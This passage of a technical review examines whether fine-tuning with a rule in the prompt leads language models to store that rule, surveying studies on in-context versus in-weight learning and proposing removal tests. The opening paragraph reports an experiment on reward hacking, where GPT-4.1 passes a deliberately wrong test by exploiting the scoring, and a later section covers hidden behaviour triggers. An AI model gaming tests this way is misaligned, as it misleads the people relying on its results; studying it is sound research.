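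They found no such effect in their other experiment. They gave GPT-4.1 programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, and counted any solution that passed all the tests as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 correct solutions, with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged hacking. Before training, the prompts had led to very different behaviour, but the fine-tuned models behaved alike whichever prompt they had trained with. A gap between prompt and data therefore doesn't always change what a model learns. In both experiments, GPT-4.1 could also already produce the behaviour on request, and shifting such behaviour is easier than storing an arbitrary assignment of colours to bays.

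### One constant rule or many different ones

The gradient argument assumes a model that can already use information in its prompt. Other researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on tasks where the networks can get the information they need either from the prompt or from what they have stored in their weights, to see which they learn to use.

In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) gave each of 1,623 handwritten characters one of two labels. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and a third one to label. The third character always matched one of the first two, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or use one stored in its weights. They varied how often the labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were right. After training, they tested the network on prompts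 whose labels contradicted those from training, to see whether it copied the label or used the stored one.

The networks tended to store labels when the labels were stable and to copy from the prompt when it was reliable. But when the prompt was always right, they went on copying even if the labels had never changed. This is the experiment closest to the depot, where the rule is constant and the text is never wrong. Ku and colleagues suggest that storing the labels may have been too hard to learn when copying worked just as well. Storage would be far easier at the depot, which has four bays rather than 1,623 arbitrary labels. In a second task, predicting points on a sine wave from ten examples, the networks switched almost entirely to storage as the wave became constant.

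When the training data contains many different rules, each one appears less often and takes longer to store. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that more diverse data slowed memorisation, but the circuit that works from the context formed at about the same pace. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, also attribute whether a model memorises or generalises to a difference in learning speed.

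Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyse a model with two separate predictors. One has a table of stored answers and looks only at the current input, while the other copies labels from the context. For each input, the model learns to use whichever has the lower error. If there are *C* possible answers and the training data contain an input *N* times, the stored answer can get within about

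$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N}{N}$$

of the lowest achievable loss. With four bays, this is about 0.35 for a colour that has appeared ten times and about 0.01 for one that has appeared a thousand times. The copying predictor has an error that does not shrink in this way, because it depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains. Frequent inputs therefore end up in the weights, and rare ones rely on the context.

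Each predictor in the analysis trains on its own loss, so the table keeps learning at full speed even while the context supplies the right answer. In an ordinary network, both routes share one loss, and the gradient argument depends on this. So although the analysis seems to imply that a model trained on thousands of parcels would store the depot's rule, it doesn't establish this for an ordinary network.

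Chan, Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, which behaved largely as the analysis predicted. The networks lost the ability to use the context as the amount of data grew, and lost it sooner for common classes than for rare ones. But in a tenth of the training items, the context contained no example of the right class. By the arithmetic used for the depot, a tenth of items without the rule would supply about 80% of the signal at the start. The experiments therefore show that networks store common answers when the context sometimes lacks an example of the right class, but they don't show what happens when the context always includes one.

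### How closely the context matches the question

The translation experiments in *Contrast Matters* are closer to ordinary fine-tuning because they start from pre-trained models of one to eight billion parameters. Each training prompt contained up to five example translations, followed by a sentence to translate. The examples were chosen at random in one version and for their similarity to that sentence in another.

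Models trained with similar examples stored less of the task. They translated worse than all the other fine-tuned models when a test sentence had no close match among the examples. Models trained with random examples gained little from a closely related example, and when one was available they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Training with a mixture of random and similar examples gave good results however closely the examples matched the test sentence. Similar examples did not have this effect in a database-query task with few labelled items, probably because even the closest examples were often not very similar.

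The depot's list always contains the answer, so it resembles the similar examples more than the random ones. It also helps more than any of them, since even a similar sentence supplies only part of a translation. If partial help already reduces how much the model stores in its weights, a complete rule would probably reduce it more.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that whether a network keeps copying labels from its prompt can even depend on whether the matching items are identical. They trained two-layer transformers on prompts with two labelled characters and a third to label, using 12,800 kinds of character whose labels never changed. One of the labelled characters was always the same kind as the third, but usually a different drawing of it. The networks soon learned to copy the matching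 character's label, then gradually lost this ability. When the two drawings were identical, the networks kept copying until the end of training. Using identical drawings had the same effect in a 12-layer network. The word "green" is identical in the depot's list and in a parcel's description, which should likewise help a model keep reading the list.

The strategy that replaced copying still depended on the prompt. The networks had stored which label belonged to which kind of character, but could use this knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong character. They were 98.7% accurate when the correct label was present in this way, and barely better than chance when it was absent. A depot model of this kind would send a green parcel to bay 7 only if a "7" appeared in its prompt. It would fail if the developer deleted the list, although its weights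 linked green to 7. Swapping two numbers in the list would distinguish this model from one that looks up the bay in the list, because only the second model's answers would follow the swap.

### How long training lasts

With longer training, networks often shift from reading information in the context to storing it in their weights, as they did in this case. Singh and colleagues also found that the two strategies helped each other because they shared the network's second layer. Networks struggled to learn copying from data where only copying worked, but they learned it quickly when given the second layer of a network trained on data that allowed both strategies. Learning one strategy can thus make the other easier to learn, so it is incomplete to describe the two only as competing to reduce the same error.

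*Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that MultiBERT, a reproduction of the language model BERT, inferred a word's part of speech from its position in the sentence early in training, but later relied on the part of speech stored for each word in its weights. Its accuracy at classifying random tokens, for which it could not have stored a part of speech, rose early in training and fell to chance by the end.

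The shift can also go the other way. In the sine-wave task, when the wave changed only moderately between training steps, Ku and colleagues' networks relied at first on what was stored in their weights and later on the examples in the context. Ku and colleagues attribute this to networks first learning whichever strategy is easier to learn, even if the other works better in the end. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sequences from several random processes and found that changing only the context length or the amount of training could switch the dominant strategy, sometimes abruptly.

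A modern language model can already use information in its prompt before fine-tuning starts, so any shift during training should be from using the rule in the prompt towards storing it in the weights. How long this takes is much less certain, because the small networks in these experiments trained for tens of thousands of steps or more, and fine-tuning runs are often far shorter.

### Fine-tuning that weakens the use of context

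Fine-tuning sometimes makes a language model rely less on its prompt, even when the training prompts contain the answers. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters on general instruction data and regularly tested them on prompts that contradicted well-known facts, such as a text implying that the capital of France is Lyon. Llama 2 followed the prompt in about 30% of cases at first. This rose to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The decline began well before the end of the first pass through the data, while scores on standard benchmarks were still rising.

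Goyal and colleagues checked some simple explanations for the decline. It remained when they removed training items that mentioned countries or capitals, so the models hadn't just memorised the facts in the test. It also remained when they kept only items that came with a context. It almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of items that the model could predict best without the context.

This explanation, like the gradient argument, depends on which items produce the largest errors. At first, these are the items that can't be answered without the context, so they dominate the gradient and train the model to use the context. As their errors shrink, the remaining gradient comes increasingly from items that the model can also answer from memory. The model can lower its loss on these by relying more on memory, and this reliance then spreads to other questions.

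Goyal and colleagues also prove a result that limits the argument about stated rules. In a one-layer transformer, the first training step on an item whose answer appears only in the context also strengthens the link between the question's subject and the answer, so the model stores some of this link even though the context supplies the answer. But the proof applies to a model that still has a large error on such items. A model that already gives the correct bay a probability of 0.98 would store much less in the same step.

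In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuned models had lost the ability to read or had stopped using it. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked eight open models about it, before and after instruction tuning. Most models made more mistakes after tuning, but only in the chat format, which marks the user's text and the model's replies. For example, Llama 2 13B Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the format and 95.8% without it. The models had mostly kept the ability to read, but the format partly suppressed it. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that models learn to rely less on the user's text in this format from training examples that they can answer without it.

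These results concern facts that the models had mostly learned in pre-training. In a small test with new facts, Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where named people live. When the prompt gave a different location from the training answer, the model always used the prompt's location before fine-tuning, but sometimes gave the memorised city afterwards. The training prompts contained only the questions, so the model had to store the answers in its weights. The test therefore shows that stored answers can override the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model would have stored them if the training prompts had included them.

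### Gains that come from the answer format

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's performance without teaching it to read the rule better or to store it. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on hundreds of tasks and tested it on tasks it had not seen. Each prompt normally began with a definition of the task. In a simplified version, they reduced the definition to a list of the permitted answers for classification tasks and removed it entirely for most other tasks. Models trained and tested with the simplified version did almost as well as those given the full definitions, whether they trained on 10 or 800 examples per task.

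Most of the early improvement came from learning the answer format. With only one training example per task, the share of answers in the right format rose from 27% to 97%. Accuracy on classification tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% expected from choosing at random among the permitted answers. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models eventually learned more than the format.

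Before fine-tuning, the corresponding depot model would reply to each parcel with a sentence about logistics. Afterward, it would reply with a single bay number chosen at random. A developer who compared only the scores before and after would see a large gain, even though the model had neither become better at reading the rule in the prompt nor stored it in its weights.

The result also casts doubt on the gradient argument's assumption that the rule in the prompt makes the training answers predictable. If a model makes little use of a definition in its prompt, the definition can't remove much of the error that would otherwise train the weights to store the rule. Models probably made little use of definitions more often in 2023 than they do now, and even then it varied between models. When Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, simplified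 definitions lowered its score on generative tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, but on classification tasks only from 45.1 to 41.7.

### A case in which keeping the instructions helped

In *AutoMaster*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a result that contradicts a simple version of the argument. They gave a strong model written advice on how to work, such as checking a claim against independent evidence, and recorded how it solved tasks. They then fine-tuned smaller models of four and nine billion parameters on 512 of these recordings. They included the advice in the training prompts in one version and left it out in the other, but kept the target outputs identical. None of the tests included the advice.

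The models trained with the advice did better in all six comparisons, by 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points. The comparisons covered command-line tasks, web research and software development. The test sets were small, with 89, 185 and 50 tasks, and repeated runs of the same model often differed by a few points, so no single comparison is very convincing. But if the advice made no difference and the comparisons were independent, these models would do better in all six only about one time in 64.

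Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping the advice in the prompt helps a model learn when an action is appropriate. The depot's answer is a single number, but their training outputs also contained the strong model's reasoning, which sometimes quoted the advice or referred to it. This difference probably matters. If the prompt lacks the advice, the smaller model has to learn to refer to text it hasn't been given. This produces large errors, and therefore large gradients, but reducing those errors may do little to improve its performance on new tasks. If the prompt includes the advice, any reasoning that repeats a rule still trains the model to produce that rule in its own output.

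## How removing the rule tests what was stored

In their *AutoMaster* experiment, Chen, Sun and colleagues tested all their models without the written advice that some had seen in training. This shows whether the advice helped the training, but not how much any model would have gained from having it in the test prompt. A full removal test needs three models: the model before fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned with the rule in every prompt, and a copy fine-tuned on the same items without the rule. The tester then runs each model with and without the rule.

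### Six scores and one ratio

The figures below are invented for illustration. They describe the parcel depot with four bays, where a model that only guesses scores 25%.

| Model | Rule in the test prompt | No rule in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned with the rule | 98% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned without the rule | 97% | 96% |

The model fine-tuned with the rule falls from 98% to 31% when the tester deletes the list of bays. Most of that 31% is luck, since the model scored 25% without the list before any fine-tuning. The internalised share measures how much of the model's performance above this baseline survives the deletion. Write *A* for accuracy, with the kind of training before the comma and the kind of test prompt after it:

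$$\text{internalised share} = \frac{A_{\text{with, without}} - A_{\text{untrained, without}}}{A_{\text{with, with}} - A_{\text{untrained, without}}} = \frac{31 - 25}{98 - 25} = \frac{6}{73} \approx 8\%$$

The share is 0 if fine-tuning didn't improve the model's answers to prompts without the rule, and 1 if deleting the rule makes no difference.

The remaining scores help explain a low share. The model fine-tuned without the rule reaches 96%, so the training answers alone were enough to teach the task. If it had also scored 31%, the likely problem would be too little training, and the rule text might have done no harm. The untrained model already scores 90% with the rule in its prompt, and fine-tuning added only 8 points, so most of the 73 points in the denominator reflect an ability to read lists that the model had before fine-tuning.

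The share is a ratio of accuracies and does not measure what fraction of the list the model has stored. A score of 31% could come from a model that does slightly better than chance on every colour. If 8% of the test parcels are yellow, it could also come from a model that has stored only the bay for yellow and picks at random for the rest (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.31). Scoring each colour separately would distinguish these cases.

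Small shares are also hard to distinguish from zero. When each score is based on 400 test parcels, the 95% range for the 6-point difference is about 0 to 12 points, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 17%. The ratio is even less stable if the untrained model already does well. If it scored 90% without the rule, the denominator would be 8 points, and a 2-point error in the numerator would move the share by 25 percentage points.

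The answer format can also distort the untrained baseline. If a chat model without the list always replied that it didn't know the depot's layout, it would score 0%, and the same 31% after fine-tuning would give a share of 32%.

Kung and Peng found a similar distortion when they compared two instruction-tuned models. T0 scored 34.0% on classification tasks and the other model scored 44.3%, but only 65% of T0's answers were permitted labels. When they restricted both models to the permitted labels, T0 scored higher, at 51.3% to the other model's 47.1%. A tester at the depot could do the same by comparing the probabilities of the four bay numbers and ignoring all other outputs.

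*Connecting the Dots* (2024) takes most of its baselines from the fine-tuned models themselves, because untrained models often refused to answer. In one experiment, models had to define functions they had learned. The baseline for each function was how often a model gave that function's definition when asked about a different function. At the depot, the baseline would be how often the fine-tuned model answers "7" for parcels that aren't green.

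### What a failure without the rule can mean

If the model still does no better than chance without the list, and the answer format isn't the cause, there are at least three possible explanations. The bay numbers may not be stored in its weights. They may be stored but retrieved only when the prompt is worded a certain way. Or deleting the list may have made the prompt so different from the training prompts that the model fails for that reason alone.

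Unfamiliar input can ruin the performance of a good model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph in a large image dataset with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the necessary information was still there.

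*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found the same kind of effect for text, where models coped much better with missing tokens if they had trained on inputs with missing tokens. Deleting a bay list is a milder change, and current models handle prompts of widely varying lengths. But a model trained on thousands of items with the same opening may have become more sensitive to the absence of that opening.

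A tester can separate these explanations by putting something else in place of the list. The table gives the expected results for three simplified models:

| What replaces the original list | Model only reads the list | Bays stored, but the list's wording is the cue | Bays stored, but short prompts disrupt the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses |
| Neutral text of equal length | Guesses | Guesses | Right |
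| A paraphrase of the list | Right | Guesses | Right |
| The list with its bay numbers exchanged | New bays | Old bays | Old bays |

Replacing the rule with neutral text, such as a paragraph about the depot's opening hours, restores the prompt's usual length without restating the rule. If accuracy recovers, the bay numbers were already stored in the weights. The text must not contain any bay numbers, because the networks studied by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues could use a stored label whenever it appeared in the prompt.

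A paraphrase keeps the information and changes the words, for example to "Bay 7 takes anything green". One paraphrase isn't enough, because rewording can change scores for reasons unrelated to storage. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, and 45 points between the best and worst prompts for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. These are extreme cases from older models.

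In Sadrieh's tests of four models, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, so a wording that hurts one example can help another. The tester should average over several paraphrases and also give them to the untrained model to check that the paraphrases are no harder to follow than the original.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes a careful check of this kind. The models had learned to produce random numbers from a distribution specified in the prompt, and all the training prompts followed one template. The test prompts added an irrelevant sentence about mild weather, rephrased the request as a question, or gave the parameters in JSON. For all 12 models, the worst result after fine-tuning was better than the best result before it.

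Wording still mattered for the smallest models. One of them had an error of 1.10 with the JSON version and between 0.53 and 0.73 with the others. The check shows that the gains didn't depend on one wording, but every version specified the distribution, so it doesn't test whether the models could do the task without that specification.

For the contradictory rule, the tester might exchange two numbers in the list, so that green parcels go to bay 1 and blue ones to bay 7. Each answer then matches the old list, the new list or neither. *When Context Misleads* (2026) scores answers in this way when the examples in a prompt follow a made-up rule but the question calls for the real one. Its main measure leaves out answers that match neither rule. Applied to the depot, it becomes

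$$\text{old-rule rate} = \frac{N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{old}} + N_{\text{new}}}$$

If the model sends 12 of 100 green parcels to bay 7, 84 to bay 1 and 4 elsewhere, the rate is 12/96, or 12.5%. A high rate is strong evidence that the weights store the old bays, provided that the untrained model follows the new list. A low rate is much weaker evidence that they don't, because a model may have stored the old bays and still follow the list in its prompt, as instruction tuning encourages.

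A real model may combine these cases. If it has stored the bay numbers and can also use a list in the prompt, it will sort parcels correctly with a paraphrased list, even if it uses the stored numbers only when the original wording is present. A more direct test of gating is to keep the original list but blank out its numbers. The prompt then contains almost all of the cue but no bay numbers, so correct answers must come from the weights.

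### Brief retraining and removable wrappers

Hooker and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by training new networks on the altered images. The depot can't do the same, because full training on prompts without the list would teach the model the bays. A tester could instead retrain the model briefly on bare prompts about red and blue parcels, then test it on green and yellow ones. The retraining items don't contain the answers for green and yellow, but if the model's only problem was the unfamiliar prompt, its performance should improve on all four colours. However, the model may learn from the retraining that bays 4 and 1 are taken, which would raise its chance of guessing the bay for a green or yellow parcel from 25% to 50%.

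A tester can also retrain the fine-tuned model on all four colours, give the same few training steps to a model that never had the rule, and compare how quickly they learn. If the fine-tuned model improves faster, its weights probably contained something useful, although its earlier training in the answer format could also explain the difference. The comparison model should therefore have had some training in the format too, for instance on a different list of bays.

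In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used relearning speed to study what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. They trained a small transformer to count how often certain letters, mostly *a*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, in some versions on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model seemed to lose its ability to count *a*. But when the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count *a* again and became worse at counting *b*. It had apparently kept counting *a* and learned to add one. They call this kind of thin, localised change a wrapper.

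They also tested models that write simple children's stories, after fine-tuning them not to include plot twists. In one version, this brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12%. They then trained the model to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen stories with twists in its original training:

| Training steps | Model that had learned twists earlier | Control model |
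|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Retraining has to be brief to show what was stored, because the earlier learning is obvious after 30 steps but can no longer be detected after 3,000.

These models were very small even by 2024 standards. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pre-trained transformers on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. In one experiment they dropped half the rules. The models soon stopped using the dropped rules in their output, but their internal representations of them stayed almost unchanged for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time the models could still interpret the dropped rules when they appeared in a prompt. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a bilingual model fine-tuned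 on one language.

Both sets of experiments concern abilities from pre-training that fine-tuning then suppressed. The depot's bays are new to the model, and a few thousand training items may leave much weaker traces. But the experiments show that a model can fail to use something its weights still contain. This may not help a developer who wants to delete the list. If the model can use the bays only after someone removes neurons or trains it again, it has not internalised the rule in the sense of being able to apply it without the text.

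Fine-tuning with the list in every prompt might also produce a wrapper. The model can already read a list, so the easiest change may be a small addition to that ability, such as a habit of replying with a bare number. In the illustrative figures, this would explain the rise from 90% to 98% with the list present and the lack of much improvement without it.

### What a success without the rule can mean

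A high score without the list needs checking too, because the model may have known the answers before fine-tuning. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which presents a method for converting a text into a small set of extra weights, reports that the original model was already competitive on one reading-comprehension dataset without seeing any text. The evaluation therefore added questions whose answers could come only from the supplied text, including questions about novel facts, facts that conflicted with the model's existing knowledge, and matched pairs of counterfactual texts.

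The depot can use the idea of matched pairs by fine-tuning a second model on a different assignment of colours to bays. If each model later gives the bays from its own training, neither earlier knowledge nor a preference for certain numbers can explain both results.

The model may also have memorised individual cases. This is harmless at the depot, because the rule is a table with four entries, and a model that has memorised them can sort any parcel. Memorisation matters for rules that extend to cases outside the training data, such as a formula that computes a bay number from a parcel's weight. Testers usually check for it with inputs held out of training, but randomly chosen ones can be too easy.

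In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then trained it on more than 95% of the sums, leaving out one block in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. The model did well near the edges of the block and failed in the middle. With a block half as wide, it got everything right again. In a random split, almost every test sum has close neighbours in the training data, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model can add.

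Training the model to write out its working digit by digit still left gaps, but in different places. The model could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, because no training example had 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Hu and colleagues also found gaps in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. Current models can add such numbers before any fine-tuning, so these failures are out of date, but a test of an unfamiliar rule should still leave whole regions of cases out of the training data.

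A tester also needs to know how many held-out answers a model would get right without having learned the rule. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency…* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that addresses this by pairing every rule with a control that has no pattern. The toolkit uses the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. One rule adds 18 to the correct answer, so 2 + 3 becomes 23. In the control, each sum gets its own fixed offset, chosen at random between 1 and 18.

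The toolkit fine-tunes one model on the rule and another on the control, using 57 of the sums, and tests both on the other 24. The control's training sums contain no clue to the held-out answers, so its score shows how well a model can do by chance and memory alone. The tester compares the rule's score with the control's score instead of with zero.

Adding 18 relies heavily on arithmetic the model can already do. Marques and colleagues therefore include a second rule, which adds 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second and 9 if it is smaller. Under this rule, 5 + 3 is 26 and 3 + 5 is 17. The control shuffles the same answers among the sums. The toolkit also records how far each answer is from the correct sum, which can reveal partial learning. A model that adds 9 where it should add 18 may have learned both offsets but not when to use them.

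With only 24 held-out sums, the results will be imprecise. By the toolkit's exact methods, a score of 0 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. If the control scores zero, the score for the rule must be at least 5 out of 24 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The manual describes the design but reports no results. Its prompts never state the rule, so a removal test would require adding the rule to the training prompts and deleting it for testing.

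### Rules and similar examples

Held-out combinations can also show whether a model follows a rule (rule-based generalisation) or compares each new case with examples it has seen (exemplar-based generalisation). Chan and colleagues train on AX, AW and BW and test on BX. In a depot version of this design, the training data would contain red parcels from two customers, Ames and Brown, but blue parcels only from Brown. A model that has learned that only colour matters would send a blue parcel from Ames to bay 1. A model that compares whole parcels would split its answers between bays 4 and 1.

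Chan and colleagues took two precautions that a tester should copy. They included an extra label unrelated to the comparison, so that they could distinguish an even split between the two plausible labels from random guessing. They also tested their large language model on a version in which both features predicted the label equally well. The model favoured colour over shape even then, so they counted only a shift from this preference as evidence of rule-based generalisation.

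Chan and colleagues' small networks generalised by rule from what was in their weights, whereas the models of Hu and colleagues relied on nearby cases. This may be because Chan and colleagues' networks only had to ignore an irrelevant feature, but Hu and colleagues' models had to do addition, which requires combining two relevant ones. Chan and colleagues also didn't test generalisation from the weights in pre-trained language models. A fine-tuned model may therefore store the outcomes of the training cases without learning a company policy as a rule.

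### Asking the model to state the rule

A tester can also ask the model what the rule is, without including it in the prompt. If the training items contained only parcels and bay numbers, the model can't describe the rule correctly just by repeating a training answer. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from training that isn't in its prompt. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues. It also mentions later examples, such as models that described their own code as insecure after fine-tuning on insecure code.

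In its best-known experiment, *Connecting the Dots* trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single item revealed the location. When asked which city the name stood for, with no distances in the prompt, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. Other models trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 functions could write definitions for most of the simple ones and compute their inverses, but struggled with more complex functions. In these tasks, fine-tuning worked better than putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt, although the models weren't allowed to reason step by step about the examples.

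A correct description may still have another source. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) distinguishes between inferring a pattern from many training examples and using facts from earlier training to explain those examples. If an earlier training set included the depot's handbook, the model might recognise the depot from its parcels and repeat the handbook's list.

Researchers can exclude lucky guesses by choosing the rule at random. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models to make choices using random weights for different attributes. When asked how much each attribute mattered to them, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Guesses from models without this training showed almost no correlation. According to the review, the fine-tuned models might have been recalling a stored fact about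 themselves instead of observing how they made decisions. Either is enough for a test of storage, since the information would have to come from the model's parameters.

A model's inability to state a rule is poor evidence that it hasn't stored the rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes that avoided five common ingredients, including garlic and butter. The training prompts never mentioned the restriction. Fine-tuning raised the share of test dishes for which the model avoided all five from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid, the model named fewer of the five than it had before fine-tuning, an average of 0.16 compared with 0.48.

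The fine-tuned model couldn't list the banned ingredients on request. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, its replies predicted its later recipes with 87.8% accuracy for individual ingredients, compared with 77.4% for always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient. The model thus had some access to what it had learned. This result comes from one small model, and larger ones may be better at listing banned ingredients.

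Self-reports are especially unreliable about what triggers a behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), fine-tuned models could describe a trained behaviour, such as switching to French, but not its trigger. Some invented one, such as a greeting in Spanish. A depot model could therefore describe the bay assignments correctly but be wrong about when it applies them, so a tester would still have to vary the prompt and check where the model sends the parcels.

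## Experiments with facts and instructions kept in the training prompt

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) tests whether fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. It uses 75 invented news items, 15 each on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events. Each item comes with five multiple-choice questions about its consequences, 375 in all.

One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*. A question then tests the addiplication of 3 and 4, with the options 7, 28, 12 and 24. The right answer is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28. The wrong options 7 and 12 are the sum and product of 3 and 4, which a model might pick from the operation's name alone. Most questions have a tempting wrong option like these, so a model that hasn't learned the news may score below the 25% expected from random guessing.

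### Teaching a model the news

Park and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt contained the news, the models with 3 billion parameters or more answered well, but the two smallest struggled. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on conversations in which the user asked about a topic such as addiplication and the assistant replied with the news item. When tested without the news in the prompt, these models did far worse than models that had no such training but had the news in the prompt.

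After four passes through the training data, the models' accuracy was almost always zero. Tempting wrong options alone are unlikely to produce such a low score. The models had probably stopped answering in the required format, perhaps because training had taught them to reply to everything with a news item. The main results look better because they use the best of 11 checkpoints from each run, including the model before any training.

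To close the gap, Park and colleagues had the models write their own training data. In the most successful version, Self-QA, a model reads a news item and writes questions about it. In a separate conversation, it reads the item again and answers each question step by step, as if it already knew the news. The training data contain the questions and answers but not the news item. Each item yields 1,024 training conversations.

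With Self-QA, the larger models did almost as well in mathematics and coding as they did with the news in the prompt. The gap was wider in the other three domains. Training on paraphrases of the news barely helped the 14-billion-parameter model. The Self-QA answers probably helped more because they apply the definition, as the test questions require.

Self-QA needed both a good enough model and good enough data. Park and colleagues trained models of every size on data written by models of every size. Some stronger models did better with a weaker model's data than the weaker model did itself. The two smallest models did not catch up even when they trained using as much computation as the 14-billion-parameter model.

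### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues then added a short exchange before each question in the Self-QA data, in which the user asked about the topic and the assistant stated the news. The questions and answers stayed the same, and the test prompts still left the news out. Models trained on this data learned almost nothing that they could use in the test. The same happened at every model size, and also when the training data consisted of paraphrases of the news or discussions of its implications. Park and colleagues named this effect contextual shadowing.

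| Training data | What comes before the answer | What the loss counts |
|---|---|---|
| News only | A request for news about addiplication | The definition |
| Self-QA | A question about addiplication | The worked answer |
| Self-QA preceded by the news | A request for news, the definition and a question | The definition and the worked answer |

The loss covered everything the assistant wrote, including the news in the last row, so the models in that row practised stating the definition in every conversation. They had probably learned to recite it, but this didn't enable them to calculate with it.

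Park and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that a model that has just read the news predicts the answer with little error, so it learns little from the answer tokens. The same argument applies to the depot's list.

The result also casts doubt on the idea that keeping advice in the prompt helped Chen, Sun and colleagues' models because the training outputs sometimes quoted it. The Self-QA answers reason step by step from the news, so they must often repeat it too. But when the news is already in the prompt, a model can repeat it by copying, which leaves little error to learn from.

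A difference in format may explain part of the failure. Each test question opened a new conversation, as in the ordinary Self-QA data, but in the data with the added exchange, the question always came second. Placing an unrelated exchange before each test question would help to check this, although the question's position alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Park and colleagues point out that textbooks and scientific papers often define a term and then use it repeatedly. If shadowing also occurs there, a model trained on whole documents may learn less from the later passages than if it were trained on those passages alone.

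### When learning the facts weakens reading

Fine-tuning on the news sometimes made the models worse at using it when it was also in the prompt. As the 7-billion-parameter model got better at answering questions from memory, it became less accurate when given the news in the prompt. Park and colleagues call this the "curse of overexposure". They saw it in most of their training runs and with every fine-tuning method, including Self-QA.

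The researchers suspect that too much exposure to the news harms the part of the network that learns from context, but their experiments don't identify the cause. Longer training often restored the lost accuracy, so the models probably hadn't lost the ability permanently.

Self-QA data train the model to answer without the news. Wang and colleagues blamed examples like these for a similar loss of context-awareness in instruction-tuned models. During fine-tuning, they added an indicator to the training examples whose answers did depend on the user's text. This reduced the loss of context-awareness in three pre-trained models without harming their general abilities.

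### Instruction tuning with supporting passages

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) presents a method for training a model to rely on the documents it receives rather than on its memory. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 29,000 instructions and responses. One version of the training data contained only the instructions and responses, while the other added a relevant passage just before each response. The researchers computed the loss only on the responses in both versions.

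The researchers then tested the models on 11 sets of questions with relevant passages in the prompt. Training with passages raised the average score by 5.5 percentage points. The gain was larger on NQ Conflict, a benchmark designed to reveal when models fail to follow the supplied text:

| Model | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
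| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

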